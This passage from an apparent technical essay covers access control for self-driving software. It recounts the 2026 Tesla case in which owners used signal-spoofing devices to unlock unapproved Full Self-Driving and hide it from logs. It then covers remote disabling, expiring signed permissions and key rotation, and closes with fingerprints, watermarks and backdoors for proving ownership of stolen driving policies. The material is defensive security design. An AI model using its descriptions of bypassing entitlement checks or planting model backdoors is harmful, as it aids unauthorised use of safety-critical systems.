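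Qin and colleagues built the systems they cite as evidence, and say that the component that traces an action's effects has run only in a software testbed. Their guarantee also depends on that component judging the effects correctly. A program can easily check whether a planned path leaves a permitted area or exceeds a speed limit. Predicting whether the path will force a cyclist to swerve is much harder, and would depend on the same uncertain perception that the driving policy uses.

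## Detecting unauthorised use and withdrawing permission

When a permission check fails to prevent unauthorised use, the manufacturer has to detect that use and stop it. Tesla had to do both in 2026, after owners in several countries switched on a driving function that regulators had not approved for their cars.

### The 2026 Tesla unlocking case

The function was Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which despite its name is a driver-assistance system that requires the driver to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Tesla launched it in South Korea in late 2025, but only for cars built in the United States, which a trade agreement exempts from Korean safety certification. Most Teslas in Korea are built in Shanghai, and the Chinese-built Model 3 and Model Y had not passed certification. At the end of April 2026, only 4,292 of the country's 180,684 Teslas (2.4 per cent)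 could legally use FSD, according to Segye Ilbo's *중국산 테슬라에 ‘FSD’ 몰래 켰다…80명 무더기 송치*.

Many of the excluded cars could run the function. Tesla builds the same computer into every car and uses a regional software lock to disable FSD where it isn't approved, as Tom's Hardware's *South Korea clamps down on Tesla drivers* explains. Owners bypassed the lock with add-on devices that falsified signals inside the car. Ready-made devices cost about €500, according to Electrek's *Tesla cracks down on FSD hacking devices, remotely shuts down access*.

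Tesla's Korean subsidiary reported the weakness to the government as a cybersecurity threat. The transport ministry announced this on 31 March and warned owners that unauthorised activation was clearly illegal, according to Digital Today.

By 9 April Tesla was disabling the function remotely. Electrek cites reports from owners in Europe, South Korea, China and Turkey. Accounts differ on how much warning owners got. TGRT Haber's *Türkiye'deki Tesla sahiplerine sessiz sedasız müdahale! Farkında bile olmadılar*, relying on a social media account that follows Tesla, reports that the company woke cars remotely and changed their software without notice. Teslarati's *Tesla hits FSD hackers with surprise move* (2026) quotes a message telling owners that their car had detected an unauthorised device and that some driver-assistance functions were off. It added that "some features may be enabled again"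 after a software update. In China, according to Electrek, notices in the car announced permanent bans, even for people who had paid for FSD.

Nobody has published a reliable worldwide count. Teslarati writes that more than 100,000 owners in China "reportedly" installed such devices, but gives no source. TGRT Haber described the number of cars Tesla had disabled by then as small. Both could be true, since the first refers to installed devices and the second to cars Tesla disabled. The Korean figure is firmer because it comes from government data obtained by a member of parliament. The Investor's *Only 2.4% of vehicles eligible, as 85 illegal activation attempts recorded* reports 85 attempts at unauthorised activation by 28 April.

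Some owners kept trying after Tesla had begun to disable cars. On 23 April the ministry announced that it had asked the police to investigate, according to Asia Business Daily's *Tesla's Unauthorized Full Self-Driving Activation Prompts Investigation Request*. On 27 October, Seoul police said they had identified 80 suspects and seized 21 devices. Some suspects had bought their devices abroad and others had built them. Korean law bans unauthorised changes to software that may affect a vehicle's safe operation. The penalty is up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 20 million won (about $15,000).

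News outlets disagree about whether police arrested the 80 people accused of illegally activating Tesla's Full Self-Driving mode. SlashGear's headline is *80 Tesla Owners Arrested For Allegedly 'Jailbreaking' Full Self-Driving Mode*, while Korea JoongAng Daily's *Police book 80 people for illegally activating Tesla’s Full Self-Driving mode* says "booked" and Mint's *Tesla FSD crackdown* (2026) uses both words. The disagreement may come from translation, because Edaily's *테슬라 'FSD', 인증 없이 켰다…80명 무더기 '적발'* (2026) uses a Korean term for catching a suspect that English reports often translate as "arrest". Schock (2026), in *Schwarzfahrer 🚗 Tesla-Fahrer knacken Full-Self-Driving-Sperre*, an article written with AI assistance, says that police referred the cases without arresting anyone. Segye Ilbo confirms that police referred the cases to an office that decides whether to prosecute. In mid-November,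 Dagens PS's *80 Teslaägare riskerar fängelse* reported that the outcome was still undecided.

In July Tesla extended FSD in Korea to older Model 3 and Model Y cars built in the United States. By the end of September, 53,477 of 238,968 Korean Teslas (22.4 per cent) could use it legally, according to Tesla Korea figures cited in Gemelli's *80 propriétaires de Tesla coréens risquent la prison pour FSD illégal* (2026). Chinese-built cars remain excluded. Tesla applied for an exemption from the Korean safety standards on 22 October, but submitted just two pages of technical description and three cover pages from a Dutch approval in support. According to Soha's *Gửi hồ sơ miễn trừ an toàn FSD 5 trang* (2026), the ministry said on 20 November that it could not review the application.

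Finland and Denmark have provisionally approved FSD, according to Dagens PS, so some Europeans may now be able to legally use the function that Tesla blocked in April. No outlet appears to have reported that Tesla lifted the permanent bans or that its promised update restored anyone's access to FSD.

### Why the check failed

The owners in these reports got past the entitlement check because the car relied on signals that a €500 device could falsify. They ran Tesla's software on the computer and in the car where Tesla had installed it, and they did not copy the driving policy or break a model lock.

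Better protection of the weights would have made no difference, because the car's software treated the owner as authorised. A manufacturer can therefore spend heavily on hiding its weights and still lose control of who uses them and where.

If the manufacturer authenticated the policy's messages to the steering and brakes with a key specific to that function, a false "permitted" signal would be useless. The manufacturer would still need to watch for people who gain access by other means.

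### Finding the cars

Tesla monitors vehicle logs for abnormal behaviour, according to Electrek. The simplest form of this monitoring compares the backend's record of which functions each car may use with the car's report of which functions it has used. A mismatch, such as an hour of automated driving reported by a car without an entitlement, indicates a problem.

But the report comes from a computer that the owner has in their possession. Korean police said that the suspects had shared ways to keep the activation out of the car's records. A security chip that numbers and signs every log entry can make tampering harder, because the backend can detect missing or altered entries. This does not help if the device prevents the car from writing the entry at all. The manufacturer then needs other evidence, such as long stretches of motorway driving during which sensors in the steering wheel measured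 hardly any force from the driver's hands.

Any such test will sometimes accuse an innocent owner, and false accusations can easily outnumber true ones when few people cheat. In late April, 176,392 Korean Teslas were not eligible for FSD, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *중국산 테슬라 ‘불법 완전자율주행’ 85건 적발*. Suppose that exactly 85 of them had a device, and that a test catches all 85 but also wrongly flags one in every thousand other cars. It would flag

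$$85 + 0.001 \times (176{,}392 - 85) \approx 85 + 176 = 261$$

cars, and two-thirds of their owners would have done nothing wrong. The true number of devices may be higher than 85, which would improve the ratio, but a manufacturer should still want a second piece of evidence before it imposes a lasting penalty.

A test that looks only for unfamiliar hardware could also flag owners who connect devices for harmless reasons, such as recording battery data. The message that Teslarati quotes mentions an unauthorised device but not any use of FSD.

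### The case for and against remote disabling

The main argument for switching the function off is safety. Regulators had not approved FSD for these cars, and Korean police said that it might misread driving conditions or act against the driver's intentions. The police did not publish the tests behind this statement, and Schock reports that they knew of no crashes caused by the devices. Still, a driver-assistance system that nobody has approved for local roads puts pedestrians and other drivers at risk without their consent.

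Remote disabling is also fast. Tesla was cutting off cars within about ten days of the ministry's warning, whereas the police investigation took six months. Tesla could already identify each car, but the government could not have cut them off itself because privacy law prevents the ministry from identifying individual owners, as Kyunghyang Shinmun reports.

The case against begins with the fact that some Korean owners of Chinese-built cars had paid more than $6,000 for FSD they could not use, according to Electrek. Others sued to get their money back. Asia Business Daily's *"Government Regulation Is the Issue"...Tesla Denies Responsibility* reports that Tesla argued at a hearing in March that government regulation was the only obstacle and that it had never promised a date. A Korean court has since rejected an owners' suit, according to SlashGear. Jakobi's *Tesla FSD* reports that in November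 a Korean consumer group accused Tesla of misleading advertising. None of this gives an owner the right to run unapproved software in traffic, but it explains why so many felt they were only switching on something they had bought.

A permanent ban goes further than safety requires. Once an owner has removed the device and the car is no longer at risk, the ban only punishes the owner. Teslarati reports that Tesla disabled the function without refunds. Electrek reports that the company also told owners it might refuse warranty repairs whether or not the device had caused the damage. A court would normally hear both sides before imposing a penalty of several thousand dollars.

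Disabling functions can also affect people who never used a device. Electrek reports that Tesla has removed driver-assistance features from used cars sold by other dealers. After Tesla extended FSD to older cars in Korea, completed sales of eligible cars on one second-hand platform rose 3.2-fold and prices of older US-built Model Ys rose by 2 per cent, according to Money Today's *With FSD unlocked, used Teslas become 'precious'* (2026). A buyer who pays extra for such a car relies on an entry in Tesla's database to keep FSD.

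The ability to withdraw permission remotely also creates risks. An intruder who took over the backend could wake any car and change its software, and a careless employee could disable thousands of cars with one badly written rule. Losing driver assistance is an inconvenience in a parked car, but at 30 metres a second it could kill someone if the driver is not paying attention.

These objections mostly concern how a manufacturer uses remote disabling and don't refute the safety argument for it. Under a reasonable policy, the manufacturer would suspend the unapproved function while the car is parked, tell the owner why, and restore whatever the owner is entitled to once the device is removed. It would permanently ban only repeated abusers and let owners appeal to someone outside the company. Tesla's message about a coming update resembles the first half of this policy, but the bans in China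 do not.

Park Yong-gap, the member of parliament who published the Korean figures, told Kyunghyang Shinmun that remote blocking and prosecution come after the fact and that the country needs prevention. Remote blocking also fails if an owner or thief keeps the car offline, because the command cannot reach it.

### Permission that runs out by itself

The manufacturer can avoid that problem by giving each permission an expiry time. A car that loses contact with the backend then loses the function after a while, and nobody has to send it anything. The process could work like this:

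1. During production, a security chip in the car creates its own secret identity key. The backend stores the matching public key.
2. The backend issues a permission that names the car, the function, the permitted area, the time of issue and the time of expiry. It signs the whole record.
3. Before automated driving starts, the car checks the signature, its own identity, its position and the time.
4. While the car is online, it regularly asks for a new permission and proves its identity by answering a fresh challenge. The backend checks whether the owner's entitlement is still valid before it replies.
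5. To withdraw permission, the backend refuses the next request and sends a signed cancellation. If the car is offline, the old permission simply runs out.

Without the signed cancellation in the last step, a stolen car that stayed online could keep using its old permission until it expired, even though the backend had refused to renew it. The car must also treat a cancellation differently from a missing reply.

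Suppose a permission lasts 24 hours and the car renews it every hour. At any moment while the car is online, the permission has between 23 and 24 hours left. If the network fails just before a renewal is due, the car can still use the function for 23 hours, so it will survive any outage of up to that length. A thief who cuts the connection just after a renewal can use the function for 24 hours. For a permission of length $T$ and a renewal interval $r$,

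$$\text{guaranteed outage cover} = T - r, \qquad \text{longest offline use by a thief} = T$$

A thief can continue unauthorised use for almost the same length of time as honest owners can withstand an outage, so a manufacturer cannot shorten the first period without also shortening the second.

| Permission lasts | Renewed | Outage it always survives | Longest offline use by a thief |
|---|---|---|---|
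| 2 hours | Every hour | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| 24 hours | Every hour | 23 hours | 24 hours |
| 7 days | Every hour | 6 days 23 hours | 7 days |
| 30 days | Every day | 29 days | 30 days |

Frequent renewal puts little load on the backend. If 100,000 cars each send one request an hour, the backend receives about 28 a second. The load can rise sharply after an outage, when all the cars try again. If they all reconnected within the same minute, the rate would be nearly 1,700 a second, so each car should wait for a random time before it retries. It has time to wait because its current permission is valid for another 22 or 23 hours.

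A permission that lasts twenty-four hours looks like a sensible starting point for a private car. A thief gains a day of automated driving at most, and a day covers most network failures. It works badly for an owner who leaves the car in an underground garage for two weeks, because the permission will have expired. That owner should still be able to drive by hand. The owner's phone could also fetch a new permission outside the garage and pass it to the car over Bluetooth.

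A driverless taxi has no manual mode to fall back on, but before accepting a passenger, its operator can check how long the car's permission remains valid. If a trip should take 40 minutes, the permission must last at least that long, plus a margin for traffic. The car can then finish the trip normally even if the connection fails on the way.

The permission stored in a car should expire sooner than the customer's subscription. In August, Tesla replaced its one-off Korean price of 9.043 million won for FSD with a subscription of 150,000 won a month, according to Segye Ilbo. The subscription expires each month unless the customer pays, but if the car stored a month-long permission, a thief could use it for up to a month. The backend should keep the monthly subscription record and give the car permission for one day at a time.

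A permission that expires after 24 hours would never end if a thief could set the car's clock back every morning. The car should therefore keep time in a protected chip that software cannot turn back, and reject any time earlier than the latest one the backend has signed. If a flat battery resets the clock, the car should get the time from the backend before it allows automated driving again.

An expiring permission to drive helps most against car thieves. It does not stop someone who buys a salvaged car for the policy's weights, because they do not need the car to drive. It also might not have stopped the devices used on Teslas, because an expired permission has no effect if another part of the car accepts a false signal that the function is still allowed. The steering and brakes must therefore reject the policy's messages once the permission has ended and the car has stopped safely.

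### Replacing keys and undoing mistakes

Keys also need replacing from time to time, which engineers call rotation, in case someone has stolen one without the manufacturer noticing. A car can create a new identity key in its chip, sign the new public key with the old secret key, and send the signed key to the backend. The backend accepts either the old or the new key for a few days, in case the car loses its connection during the change, and then stops accepting the old one.

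That procedure is unsafe if a thief has the car's key, because the thief could use it to register a new one. If the manufacturer knows this has happened, the backend should block the old key at once and require the owner to bring the car to a workshop, where staff can check that the new key comes from a chip in that car.

The key the backend uses to sign permissions is far more valuable, since anyone who has it can issue permissions for the whole fleet. Expiry gives no protection because the thief can keep issuing new permissions. The manufacturer can prepare by installing two public keys in every car and keeping the private key for the second on a device with no network connection. If the first private key leaks, the manufacturer can use the second to sign a message instructing cars to stop trusting the first. Offline cars will keep accepting forged permissions until they reconnect, so each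 car could also require a live response from the backend at least once a month.

Mistakes are more common than stolen keys, and the manufacturer will make some of them. Recovery is easiest if the backend suspends a permission before it cancels anything permanently. A suspended car keeps its identity key, so it can prove its identity and receive a new permission at the next renewal, within an hour of someone correcting the error. If the backend erased the key, the car could no longer identify itself, and the owner would have to visit a workshop.

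A manufacturer can limit wrongful suspensions by applying a new detection rule to a few cars first. Suppose a rule wrongly suspends the driving function in 1 per cent of the cars it examines, which would affect 1,000 owners in a fleet of 100,000. If the manufacturer tries the rule on 1,000 cars and waits a day for complaints, about ten owners lose the function before anyone notices. The manufacturer should also record which rule caused each suspension, so that staff can reverse all the suspensions from a faulty rule together.

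### Recognising a stolen policy from its behaviour

None of these measures works against a policy that a thief has copied into other cars, because those cars do not request permission from the manufacturer. The manufacturer first has to discover that the copy exists. This is hard because it can observe only how a rival's car drives from the outside, and most competent policies drive similarly on ordinary roads.

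A developer can look for a fingerprint, which is a peculiarity the policy acquired during ordinary training, or add a watermark, which is a peculiarity the developer puts there on purpose.

FLARE, the method that Tekgul and Asokan published in 2023, uses a fingerprint. It searches for one faint pattern, called a mask, that changes the original policy's decisions when added to many different images. The search keeps only masks that have the same effect on modified copies of that policy and a different effect on policies that someone else trained independently. The investigator then shows the masked images to the suspect policy and counts how often it chooses the same action as the original:

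$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\pi_{\text{suspect}}(s_i + m) = \pi_{\text{original}}(s_i + m)\big]$$

Here $s_i$ is an image, $m$ is the mask and $n$ is the number of images. The bracket equals 1 if the two actions match and 0 if they differ. Tekgul and Asokan reported 100 per cent agreement for stolen copies and no false accusations of independent policies. They tested policies that play Atari video games, where a player chooses from a small set of moves.

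A car's steering angle can take any value, so the investigator would have to decide how close two angles must be to count as a match. If the margin is wide, almost every pair of policies will match on a straight road. The test also requires a way to feed altered images to the suspect policy. A court could order a rival company to allow this, but the manufacturer needs some evidence to persuade the court.

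A watermark that an observer can detect in video of a robot's motion could supply that evidence. Researchers at the University of Cambridge described one in December 2025. Many robot policies choose their movements with a small random variation. The Cambridge method gives that variation a rhythm that looks random to anyone without a secret key. Each movement on its own is as likely as before, so the robot should perform its task equally well. Someone with the key can search for the rhythm in the footage, even though the robot's weight and joints have smoothed it and the camera's timing does not match the robot's. The researchers detected the watermark on simulated and real robots.

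A simplified calculation shows why a long recording helps. Suppose the hidden pattern moves the vehicle by an amount $\varepsilon$, to the left or right in a secret order, while road bumps and camera errors add unrelated movement of typical size $\sigma$. If an investigator compares $n$ independent measurements with the secret order, the match stands out from chance by about

$$z = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{n}$$

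standard deviations. If the pattern is a tenth as large as the unrelated movement, 2,500 measurements give $z = 5$, which would happen by chance about once in 3.5 million tests. At 20 measurements a second, that takes a little over two minutes. Real footage would have to be longer, because measurements taken 50 milliseconds apart are not independent.

In a car, the pattern has to be large enough to film and small enough to be safe. Let the front wheels swing by $\delta$ radians to each side, $f$ times a second, in a car with a distance $b$ between its axles. At speed $v$, and ignoring tyre slip, the car moves sideways by

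$$y = \frac{v^2\,\delta}{b\,(2\pi f)^2}$$

to each side. Take a swing of 0.05 degrees at 30 metres a second, with 2.8 metres between the axles. At one swing a second, the car moves about 7 millimetres each way, which a camera at the roadside would struggle to see. At one swing every five seconds it moves about 18 centimetres, which is easy to film but uses up a fifth of the 90 centimetres that a car 1.8 metres wide has on either side in a 3.6-metre lane. A usable watermark would probably lie somewhere between the two, or appear in small changes of speed instead. Many driving policies also have no random variation to begin with, so their developers would have to add some and show that it does no harm.

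*Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) proposes an ownership check for a newer kind of policy, which takes in images and a written instruction and produces a robot's movements. The check relies on a backdoor, a hidden response triggered by a particular pattern. Some model locks also use backdoors, but here the policy works normally without the pattern, and the hidden response identifies who trained it.

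A car must never respond to the pattern with a dangerous movement, because anyone who discovered the pattern could print it on a poster beside the road. The developer could instead make the pattern change something that does not affect the driving, such as the scores the policy gives to paths it rejects. The investigator would then again need a court or a cooperative insider to get access to the policy's internal results.

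No published study appears to have tested any of these methods on a road car. Each would probably work best against a thief who copies the weights and changes little. Heavy retraining could weaken a backdoor or a hidden rhythm, for the same reason it weakens a lock. A rival who trains a new network to imitate recordings of the car's driving might never copy the mark. The new network would learn the average movement and discard small variations, and the recordings are unlikely to include the secret pattern.

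The developer also has to convince others that a match is genuine. Someone who searches through enough patterns afterwards may find one that seems to link two unrelated policies. The developer can rule this out by choosing the secret key or masks before releasing the policy and depositing a cryptographic digest of them with a third party. The digest is a short value calculated from the secret that reveals nothing useful about it and would not match any other secret. If a dispute arises years later, the developer reveals the secret, and the court can check it against the digest to confirm that it existed before the suspect's car was on the road.
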